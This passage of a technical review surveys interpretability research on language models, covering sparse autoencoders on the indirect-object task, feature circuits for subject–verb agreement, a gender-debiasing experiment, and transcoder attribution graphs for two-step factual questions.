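**Interpretability.** The researchers compare the sentences that activate a feature with the sentences that fit a description, such as "the indirect object is Mary". Precision is the share of the feature's sentences that fit the description, and recall is the share of the fitting sentences that activate the feature. The F1 score combines them:

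$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} .$$

Each feature gets the description with the highest F1 score. The possible descriptions include combinations of a name with a position and groups of several names. For example, a feature might be active on 50 sentences, 40 of which have Mary as the indirect object. If Mary is the indirect object in 60 sentences overall, the description "Mary is the indirect object" has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.73.

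F1 depends only on when a feature is active, so the researchers also check whether high-scoring features affect the model's answer. They keep or remove those features and measure the logit difference, and they repeat the editing test using the features that best match the old and new values.

### How the first SAEs did

The supervised dictionary's edits agreed with the true counterfactual more than 80% of the time, except for edits to the subject's name, where making no change often gave the same prediction.

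It also revealed that name mover 10.0's query contains the indirect object's name, which name movers 9.6 and 9.9 have already written at the last token. This lowers 10.0's attention to the indirect object, and the subject's name lowers its attention to the subject. The head therefore relies mainly on position to choose between the two.

The researchers trained one set of SAEs (task SAEs) on activations from IOI sentences and another on activations from general web text. The table gives the results from the 2024 version.

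| Dictionary | Features changed per edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 2 (one removed, one added) | over 80% agreement with the counterfactual |
| Task SAEs | 2 to 6 | changed position, and the indirect object to a small extent |
| General-text SAEs | often 32 or more | some effect, but often by removing nearly the whole reconstruction |
| Task SAEs with frozen random directions | 2 to 6 | much worse than ordinary task SAEs, on a par with general-text SAEs |

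The last row is a control, with SAEs also trained on IOI sentences but with their dictionary directions fixed at their random starting values. Ordinary task SAEs did much better, so they had learned something useful about the task. The general-text SAEs did no better than sums of random directions, although this comparison appears only in the 2024 version.

The comparison also favored the frozen SAEs, because they were trained on IOI sentences. A fairer control for the general-text SAEs would be SAEs with frozen random directions, trained on web text. The general-text SAEs had 8,192 features each, of which 20–90% were dead, depending on the head. The layer 5 SAE that led to the "and" features was six times larger and covered all the heads together. The result therefore doesn't show that every SAE trained on general text is useless for IOI.

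Korznikov and colleagues applied similar controls to SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The controls did almost as well as ordinary SAEs on automatic interpretability scores (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better on a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). This is good evidence that the standard metrics are too easy to satisfy, but it doesn't show that random features are as good as learned ones. Some of the closest matches came from a control whose directions could change as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting directions. Such a direction can be $0.8r+0.6t$, where $r$ is the starting direction and $t$ is a perpendicular direction learned from the data. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions have a similarity close to zero, so a control that reaches a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction has learned a lot.

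Many of the general-text features were interpretable even though they were bad for editing. In the output of name mover 9.9, one feature, with an F1 of 0.95, was active only for "Ashley". Another, with an F1 of 0.86, was active for 23 names, about half of which begin with E. A label can describe such a group accurately, but removing the feature doesn't remove one particular name.

For task SAEs, keeping only the features with an F1 of at least 0.6 preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them caused much of the loss that mean ablation causes. But 0.6 is a low threshold for position. If half the sentences have the indirect object first, a feature that is active on every sentence has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for "the indirect object comes first", which gives an F1 of 0.67. This part of the test could therefore count a feature as representing position even if it carries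 no information about it. The researchers required an F1 of 0.8 in most of their other evaluations, which excludes this case.

### Feature occlusion

Name mover 10.0's query contains both names, and the model uses both, since removing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. But the task SAEs learned features for most indirect objects and very few subjects. The researchers call this feature occlusion.

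They varied the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty and the length of training to check that they hadn't chosen bad settings. They used up to 8,192 features, although the supervised dictionary needs fewer than 500, and 100,000 sentences, which is more than the number of possible combinations of names and position. At the best settings, the SAEs had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5 for about 85% of the 216 names as indirect objects, but never for more than 22 of the names as subjects.

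In the supervised dictionary, the vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects. The researchers suspected that this caused the occlusion, so they subtracted a fraction of the indirect object's vector from each activation and trained new SAEs. As they increased the fraction, the SAEs learned more features for subjects and fewer for indirect objects. The result was similar for artificial activations, each the sum of a longer and a shorter random vector. The SAEs found nearly all the longer vectors but fewer of the shorter ones. This difference disappeared when the researchers lowered the F1 threshold enough, so the SAEs had partly learned the shorter vectors.

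The sparsity penalty gives one reason why a small difference in length could matter. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that under such a penalty, a feature has to improve the reconstruction enough to justify its strength. Suppose a single feature represents a vector of length $m$, and the loss is the squared error plus $\alpha$ times the feature's strength. The best strength is $m-\alpha/2$, and using the feature lowers the loss by

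$$\left(m-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^2 .$$

With $\alpha=1$, learning a vector of length 3 lowers the loss by 6.25 and learning one of length 2.5 lowers it by 4, so a 20% longer vector gives a 56% larger reduction. This explains why training might favour the longer vectors, but not why SAEs with thousands of spare features don't also learn the shorter ones.

Occlusion is a problem for anyone who uses an SAE to list a model's variables. In this task, the subject's name affects the answer about as much as the indirect object's name does, but most subjects' names would be missing from the list.

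### Feature over-splitting

Position has only two values, so two features should be enough to represent it. In the same query, the task SAEs instead learned ten or more. Each was active on a small group of sentences with the same position, and the groups hardly overlapped. The sentences in a group had no other obvious similarity.

SAEs trained from different random starts, or on different sentences, learned position features that were more alike than chance would predict, which suggests that they weren't just memorising quirks of their training data. The researchers also reproduced the splitting in a simple model. They drew points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with $\mu$ long enough that over 95% of points clearly belong to one cloud or the other. An SAE with two features can learn one for each cloud, but an SAE with 1,000 features pointing towards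 randomly drawn points can have a lower loss than the best two-feature SAE, at every penalty they tried. They estimated these losses for unlimited data, so the loss itself favours splitting the variable, and more training data wouldn't fix this.

### Why later SAEs did better

A month later, Makelov, Lange and Nanda wrote in *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (2024) that their first comparison had been unfair to SAEs. They had used a basic design and chosen among the trained SAEs by general measures such as sparsity. This time they improved the training and chose the SAEs whose edits came closest to the counterfactual activations. They also tried top-K SAEs and gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is. Each edit could change only two features, the same number as a supervised edit.

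Gated SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary's edit accuracy, although their edits removed more of the reconstruction. Top-K SAEs did better than Gated SAEs in most cases, even when limited to three active features per activation. The researchers changed several things at once and didn't test which change helped most. When they chose features by F1 score instead of greedy search, the edits were less accurate.

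Makelov (2024) reports the same experiments more systematically in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*. The title claims slightly more than the abstract, which says top-K SAEs "can almost match supervised features in terms of edit quality".

The early and late results are compatible. Basic SAEs chosen without regard to editing did badly, while better SAEs trained on IOI sentences and chosen for editing did well. Neither result shows that someone who knew nothing about the circuit could have found its variables this way. SAE training doesn't use labels, but the rest of the later procedure depends heavily on knowledge of the task. The researchers trained the SAEs on sentences that vary in little besides the names, the order and a few objects and places. They used counterfactual sentences to choose the SAEs and, in the greedy version, to choose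 the features for each edit. They set the number of active features to three because they already believed that three attributes matter.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* adds two tasks in its 2025 version, and their results fit this explanation. One task uses GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1705 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be higher than 05. With SAEs trained on this task, changing two features produced the counterfactual prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% when no features were changed.

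The other uses a small model trained on children's stories. A story says that a child loves an animal and a sport, such as cats and football, and ends "really loved both". Here the top-K SAEs were trained on the same stories as the model. A supervised edit made the new animal score highest among the animals 73% of the time, close to the 77% for patching the whole activation. Changing up to eight SAE features had a smaller effect than either. The model and task were also different, so the training data may not be the only reason, but the result suggests that better designs alone don't close the gap.

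Choosing the right features also matters for steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, got results two to three times better by leaving out features with little understandable effect on the output. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs came close to a light form of fine-tuning on a steering benchmark once a supervised procedure selected and labelled the features.

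### Are human-chosen attributes a fair standard?

The supervised dictionary uses attributes that people chose. Makelov, Lange and Nanda point out that an SAE could fail to match it because the SAE has learned a different but equally good description.

For example, suppose the names form a ring, and each feature represents two neighbours, such as Anna and Mary, Mary and Mike, or Mike and Paul. Each name then activates two features. No feature represents Mary alone, so the best F1 for "Mary" is only 0.67 if all names are equally common. We can still change Mary to Mike by removing the "Anna or Mary" feature and adding the "Mike or Paul" feature. This dictionary would therefore get credit in the greedy editing test but not in a search for one feature per name. The researchers think their SAEs learned something more like this than like the supervised dictionary.

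The later SAEs provide some evidence for that view. Their features for indirect objects pointed in similar directions to the supervised vectors, but their position features did not, probably because of over-splitting. Edits made with gated SAEs worked better than edits made with basic ones, but the gated SAEs' features were slightly less similar to the supervised vectors, so grading by similarity would have ranked them lower.

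Some choices of attributes fit the model better than others. Describing each sentence by its first, second and third names seems equally natural, but it produced poor reconstructions. Giving each name a different vector for each position produced nearly the same reconstructions as the original attributes, and the new vectors mostly behaved like a name vector plus a shared position vector. This supports treating name and position as separate variables.

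Passing all three tests doesn't establish what the position variable represents. All the templates join the names with "and", so the vector for "first" would be identical if the model tracked "and" instead of order. The supervised dictionary could therefore pass with the position attribute mislabeled.

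## Circuits made of sparse features for subject–verb agreement

Kissane and colleagues could not trace a complete circuit of features for the IOI task, partly because their method stopped at every MLP. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) instead used gradients, which pass through MLPs, to build circuits whose nodes are SAE features rather than attention heads. Their main test was subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb.

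| Sentence type | Example | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | "The parents" | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers" | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers like" | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | "The secretaries near the cars" | has / have |

Each sentence comes with a counterfactual that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The researchers studied Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For Pythia-70M, they trained 19 SAEs, one for the word embeddings and three for each of the model's six layers (attention output, MLP output and residual stream). For Gemma-2-2B, they used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs.

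### The indirect effect of a feature

The importance of a feature is its indirect effect, which is the result of patching that feature alone. Take "The girl that the teacher sees" as the clean sentence and "The girls that the teacher sees" as the counterfactual. The metric $m$ is the log-probability of "have" minus that of "has", which equals their logit difference. If $a$ is the feature's strength, its indirect effect is

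$$\text{IE}=m(x_{\text{clean}}\mid a=a_{\text{patch}})-m(x_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the strength the feature has in the counterfactual run.

Computing this exactly takes one run of the model per feature. In Pythia-70M, about 1,900 features are active at an average token, so even a six-word sentence would need thousands of runs. Attribution patching avoids this by assuming that $m$ changes in a straight line as the feature's strength changes:

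$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}}=\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a_{\text{clean}}}(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Two forward passes give every feature's two strengths, and one backward pass gives every gradient.

The estimate fails when the slope at the clean value is unrepresentative. Suppose $m=\text{ReLU}(a-1)$, with a strength of 0 in the clean run and 4 in the counterfactual run. The true effect is 3, but the slope at 0 is zero, so attribution patching gives 0. Integrated gradients average the slope at several points between the two values:

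$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}}=\Big(\frac1N\sum_{\alpha}\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}}+(1-\alpha)a_{\text{patch}}}\Big)(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}}).$$

With $N=10$ and $\alpha=0,\,0.1,\dots,0.9$, the points are 4, 3.6, 3.2 and so on down to 0.4. The slope is 1 at eight of them and 0 at the other two, so the estimate is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact patching. Attribution patching estimated the effects of most features accurately but underestimated those in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients, which need more backward passes. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses a single backward pass, as attribution patching does, but treats attention weights and other nonlinear factors as constants. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on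 the IOI task, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP found feature circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients.

### Nodes, edges and SAE errors

The procedure for building a circuit has four steps.

1. Rewrite every activation as its SAE features plus the SAE error, as Kissane and colleagues did for layer 5.
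2. Estimate the indirect effect of each feature and each error at each token position, and average over the sentence pairs.
3. Keep the nodes whose average effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold $T_N$.
4. Estimate the effect of each connection between them, and keep those above a second threshold, $T_E$.

The effect of a connection from node $u$ to a later node $d$ is the product of three numbers: how much patching changes $u$, how much $d$ directly changes per unit change in $u$, and how much $m$ changes per unit change in $d$. If these are 2, 0.5 and 0.3, the effect is 0.3. "Directly" means that the researchers hold every node between $u$ and $d$ constant, as in path patching.

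Researchers choose the thresholds that determine the circuit's size. For agreement across a relative clause in Pythia-70M, $T_N$ was 0.1 and $T_E$ was 0.01.

Nobody can interpret an SAE error, the part of an activation that the features miss, but leaving errors out would change the model under study. Keeping each error as a node shows how much of the behaviour passes through it. However, an error node is an entire vector, so it can carry far more information than a feature can.

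### From subject to verb

In Pythia-70M, the circuit for sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees" has 86 nodes. Marks and colleagues labelled its features by hand and grouped them by function.

1. At "girl", features in the early layers detect a singular noun. For "girls", other features detect a plural one.
2. At "that", features detect the start of a relative clause. Many of the same features also detect the start of a prepositional phrase.
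3. At "sees", features detect the end of the clause, and attention brings the subject's number to this position.
4. Also at "sees", features that promote one verb form raise "has" over "have".

The features that detect the subject's number also promote matching verb forms in general, through a shorter route that doesn't involve the clause.

Gemma-2-2B's circuit has 223 nodes and contains both routes, plus a kind of feature that Marks and colleagues did not find in Pythia-70M. These features track whether a noun phrase's main noun is singular or plural, and stay active until the phrase ends. One feature in layer 12 is active throughout plural noun phrases but switches off during a singular phrase inside them. Such a feature could keep "girls" from being confused with "teacher".

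The labels for the clause features are probably incomplete. Both sentences in a pair contain the same clause, so a feature that responded only to the clause's boundaries would have the same strength in both runs and an indirect effect of zero. Any boundary feature in the circuit must also vary with the subject's number. It might carry the number across the clause as well as mark where the clause starts or ends. Finding features that only mark boundaries would require sentence pairs in which the clause differs.

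The circuit also leaves much of the behaviour unexplained. Marks and colleagues chose a small circuit so that they could label every node, and its faithfulness is only 0.21 in each model.

In each model, the circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases share more than 85% of their features, so the models seem to handle both interruptions similarly. These circuits overlap less with those for the two sentence types in which nothing separates the subject from the verb. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found a similar sequence in Pythia-1B without using SAEs. Neurons at the subject amplify its grammatical number, one attention head (head 7 in layer 13) carries it to the position before the verb, and other neurons there promote or oppose the matching verb form.

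### Features compared with neurons

Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness on sentences not used to find the circuit, setting every node outside the circuit to its average value at that position. They defined completeness more simply than Wang and colleagues did, as the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit. A complete circuit scores 0 because the model cannot do the task without it. For comparison, they built neuron circuits in the same way.

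| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-circuit nodes that recover most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons that recover half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Feature-circuit nodes to ablate to remove the ability | a few | a few |
| Neurons to ablate for the same effect | hundreds | thousands |

The figures make the features look better than they should, for two reasons. First, they were measured with the SAE errors included. Deleting the residual stream's errors severely limits how faithful a circuit can be, though deleting the attention and MLP errors does less harm. Second, the comparison used the coordinates of each component's output as neurons, which was a poor choice. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the MLPs' hidden units and the RelP method instead, and needed only about 200 neurons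 for near-perfect faithfulness on this task in Llama 3.1 8B.

The evaluation also left out the first third of the circuit, because early nodes tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words. The scores therefore provide little evidence about the stage where the model first detects whether the subject is singular or plural.

Human raters found sparse features in Pythia-70M easier to interpret than neurons. On an interpretability scale from 0 to 100, the 30 most important features in the relative-clause circuit averaged 62.3, random features 52.8, and the 30 most important neurons 30.2. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and they often described a feature by topic ("text about politics") when its pattern was grammatical ("plural nouns"), which is a weakness in an evaluation of features used for a grammatical task.

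### Removing gender from a profession classifier

If the feature labels are right, people should be able to use them to predict the effect of deleting a feature. Marks and colleagues tested this with short professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. They trained a linear classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every training example right by detecting gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

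The method, which they call SHIFT, did not use the test set's labels to choose features.

1. Find the features that matter to the classifier on the training biographies. With only one input and no counterfactual, the indirect effect is that of setting a feature to zero.
2. Read the texts that activate each feature, and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
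4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still removed.

The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features in Pythia-70M's circuit to be irrelevant, including one that was active on female-related words and promoted "husband" and "née". They kept a feature that was active on "RN" and "nurse". In Gemma-2-2B, they judged 43 of 46 features to be irrelevant.

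Each cell in the table lists, in percent, accuracy for profession, accuracy for gender, and profession accuracy in the worst of the four groups. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% for gender.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 / 87.4 / 24.4 | 67.7 / 81.9 / 18.2 |
| Remove random features | 61.8 / 87.5 / 24.4 | 67.3 / 82.3 / 18.0 |
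| Remove features judged irrelevant | 88.5 / 54.0 / 76.0 | 76.0 / 51.5 / 50.0 |
| The same, then retrain | 93.1 / 52.0 / 89.0 | 95.0 / 52.4 / 92.9 |
| Classify by similarity to 20 chosen keywords | 83.3 / 60.1 / 67.7 | 90.2 / 50.1 / 86.7 |
| Remove features chosen with test labels | 88.5 / 54.3 / 62.9 | 80.8 / 53.7 / 56.7 |
| Remove neurons chosen with test labels | 75.5 / 73.2 / 41.5 | 65.1 / 84.3 / 5.6 |
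| Train on balanced data | 93.0 / 49.4 / 91.9 | 95.0 / 50.6 / 93.1 |

After retraining, both classifiers did about as well as ones trained on balanced data. In Gemma-2-2B, deleting features without retraining also damaged the classifier's ability to recognise professions, and the keyword method did better until retraining. The researchers had also used the balanced data to choose the Gemma layer where the original classifier generalised worst, which left the most room for improvement.

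This is stronger causal evidence than the circuit search alone, because the researchers judged the features from texts and deleting them then had the predicted effect on new biographies. However, the evidence is about the deleted features as a group, and a few of the 55 could account for most of the change. The random control is also weak, since a randomly chosen feature is seldom active and seldom matters. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers left only three of the 46 features undeleted. Deleting all 46 would have shown how much their judgement contributed.

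### Does a circuit belong to its task?

Researchers find circuits like these by averaging over many sentences, and usually test them only on the task they came from. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether the same nodes matter from one example to the next (consistency) and whether they matter more for their own task than for others (specificity). They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions.

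For each of 1,000 examples, they took the 10% of nodes with the highest estimated effects. The task circuit $S$ consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of these single-example circuits $C_i$. Consistency is the average share of a single-example circuit that the task circuit covers:

$$\text{reuse}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

To measure specificity, they ablated a task's own circuit and, separately, each of the other five tasks' circuits, then compared the losses in accuracy on that task. If accuracy on addition falls by 60 points without its own circuit and by an average of 35 points when each of the others is ablated, the specificity gap is 25 points.

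Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs had a median reuse of 88.6%, but an average specificity gap of only 0.7 points. For example, deleting the circuit for science questions typically hurt addition about as much as deleting the addition circuit did. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were more specific but reused less, with a gap of 29.4 points and a median reuse of 3.9%. These figures come from a version of integrated gradients. RelP gave the same contrast, but the two methods often chose different components. On a scale from 0 to 1, their circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while the integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

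In one of the Llama models, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Deleting a component that every task needs will damage any task, so damage to one task doesn't show that the component has a special role in it.

Features might have been as consistent as heads and as specific as neurons. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs for the residual stream after each of its 26 layers. Here the specificity gap is a percentage of each task's normal accuracy.

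| Nodes in Gemma-2-2B | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits (226 nodes against 2,242 on average), and deleting them impaired the model about as much. But they were only slightly more consistent, and most of that improvement came from the addition task, where reuse rose from 4% with neurons to 41% with features. SAEs with four times as many features gave similar results on the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried them.

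On IOI, deleting the 256 features in the task circuit left accuracy at 100%. Deleting each sentence's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between sentences. This is plausible, but the second deletion removed at least four times as many features, which may account for some of the extra damage.

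Low reuse doesn't necessarily mean the model solves each example differently. "The indirect object's name" is a single variable, but if each name has its own feature, different nodes will represent it in a sentence about Mary and one about Paul. Over-splitting, which Makelov and colleagues found in SAEs trained on IOI sentences, would have the same effect even on a variable with two values, such as position. A circuit that keeps only the features common to most examples could therefore leave out the variable that determines the answer.

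A circuit can also combine several mechanisms. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped text by how Pythia-70M processes it, and one group consisted of sequences that count upwards. For a heading such as "Chapter 4", the circuit contained both general features for the next item in a sequence and narrow features that respond to a repeated pattern around a particular number. A single graph for the whole group doesn't show which mechanism produced a given answer.

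Li and Subramani did not test agreement, where reuse might be higher because the sentences follow fixed templates and the main variable has only two values. But Marks and colleagues computed their faithfulness and completeness scores only on agreement sentences, so the scores can't show whether the model needs the same features for unrelated tasks. To justify calling the 86 nodes an agreement circuit, researchers would also have to delete them and check which other tasks Pythia-70M can no longer do.

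## Finding the middle step in two-step questions

In the agreement task, the text shows whether the subject is singular or plural, but other tasks seem to need an intermediate variable that the text never mentions. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would work out the middle step, that Dallas is in Texas, and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. A language model could do the same, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence of both routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

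### Replacing the MLPs with transcoders

An SAE describes an activation but doesn't show how an MLP computed it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this in 2024 with transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP's output from its input using sparse features. By replacing the MLP with a transcoder, researchers can trace one feature's effect on another without following it through thousands of neurons.

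Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

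Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the features' strengths, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which is only a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a smaller, 18-layer model, using prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. The two models' top predictions matched on half of these prompts.

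To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the copy. At each layer and position, they add an error node containing what the transcoder failed to reproduce. They also hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. This "local" replacement model gives exactly the same output as Haiku. The corrections guarantee that match, so it is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

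Fixing those quantities also makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The effect of source $s$ on target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's strength and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear paths between them. Suppose a Texas feature receives 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 from a Dallas feature, 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 from a feature for the word "state", and 0.4 from an error node. Its total input is 3.0, two thirds of it from Dallas. An attribution graph shows these effects for the whole prompt, from the input tokens to the answer. Since the full graph can have millions of edges, the researchers prune it, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour.

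### The graph for the Dallas prompt

Lindsey and colleagues read the texts that activate each remaining feature and grouped the features by hand. The "Texas" group contains features for Texas-related contexts, including one for the state's law and government. The "say Austin" group contains features that promote the answer, including one that activates on landmarks in central Texas.

In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, with some contribution from features for "state". Features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both raise the score of "Austin", partly through the "say Austin" features. The Dallas features also connect directly to the "say Austin" features, bypassing Texas.

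All of this describes the local replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Haiku itself to test whether it works the same way.

### Suppressing and substituting Texas in the original model

The researchers finalized their labels and groups before running the interventions. They then set each group's features to −2 times their normal strength and recorded Haiku's next-token probabilities.

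| Suppressed group | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin (98%) |
| Dallas | Albany (34%) or Sacramento (33%) |
| Texas | no clear answer: Austin falls to 6%, and nothing exceeds 11% |
| "capital" | Texas (66%) |
| "say a capital" | Texas (76%) |
| "state" | Austin (91%) |

Suppressing "capital" gives the most informative result. Without that word, the question is only which state contains Dallas, and Haiku answers "Texas". The model can therefore lose the second step and still keep the result of the first.

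The substitution experiment tests the middle step more directly. Lindsey and colleagues ran similar prompts about other cities and found the features that took the place of the Texas features. They then activated these features while the model processed the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features.

| City in the other prompt | Features substituted for Texas | Strength | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
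| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

This resembles an interchange intervention with a causal model that has a variable for the region, and all five predictions were right. But an interchange would copy the features at their normal strengths, whereas these experiments amplified them, especially when the region was not a US state. They also gave the Texas features negative strengths, which no ordinary input can produce. The results show that Haiku can compute a capital from such features, but it is less certain how much Haiku relies on them at ordinary strengths.

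These results also don't settle whether the California features represent the state or just the answer "Sacramento". The "Texas" answers in the suppression experiment suggest they represent the state. A stronger test would be to insert the California features into a prompt that asks for something other than the capital, such as the state's largest city, and check whether the model answers "Los Angeles".

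The interventions are also a limited test of the graph. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so Lindsey and colleagues choose a range of layers to edit and prevent the edit from causing further changes within that range. The effects on other features within the range match the graph by construction, so the researchers regard changes in the model's answer as the best evidence.

More general tests also support the graphs only partly. In Ameisen and colleagues' experiments, a graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they made the same change in the original and replacement models, the effects one layer later were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over later layers. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying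 insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt. Haiku's weights are not public, but several groups have since reimplemented the method for open models such as Gemma-2-2B, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

### The direct route from Dallas to Austin

The model reaches "Austin" partly through two-step reasoning and partly through the direct connection. Lindsey and colleagues describe the two routes as working side by side.

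Suppressing the Texas features doesn't show how strong the direct route is. If the Texas features add 3 to the score of "Austin" and the direct route adds 1, deleting the Texas features would leave a score of 1. Setting them to −2 times their strength would add −6 and bring the total to −5, so the answer would change even though the direct route still works. Measuring that route would require removing the Texas contribution without reversing it.

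The transcoder may also exaggerate direct routes. A cross-layer feature can write to every later layer, so it can reproduce the result of a long computation in one step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* showed, in a toy model with a known circuit, that such transcoders can replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of single steps that matches the model's outputs but misrepresents how it computes them. It also showed that common sparsity penalties can encourage this.

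Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduces the chain to features in layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read but hides a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other.

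The method is biased towards short paths, so the edge from Dallas to "say Austin" could be a memorised association in Haiku or a shortened version of a longer path. The bias also makes the Texas step more credible, since it appears in the graph anyway.

### Why the model attends where it does

The graph shows what attention heads carry from one token to another, but not why they attend to those tokens. In the Dallas prompt, for example, it doesn't show why information about Dallas reaches the last position. Ameisen and colleagues' interventions also keep the attention weights fixed, so they miss any effect a feature has by changing where a head attends.

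Because of this gap, a graph can explain very little. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the original graph has a strong direct edge from the first "Sally" to the answer. It doesn't show how the model chose that token to copy, which is the interesting part.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, as Kissane and colleagues had done for one route through the IOI circuit. Their method also calculates how much of each edge in the graph passes through each head, so researchers can find the heads that matter before asking why they attend where they do.

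For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in these heads' attention computation. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunts' names instead. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the researchers froze the attention of all the other heads, probably because other heads otherwise compensate, as the backup heads do in the IOI circuit.

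One difficulty with the method is that an edge between distant transcoder features can pass through a chain of several heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. But the effects through MLPs are then no longer linear, and an attribution may apply only to the prompt under study. The method also doesn't fully explain the attention weights, because each weight depends on how a position's score compares with the scores at other positions.

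### Do the errors carry computation?

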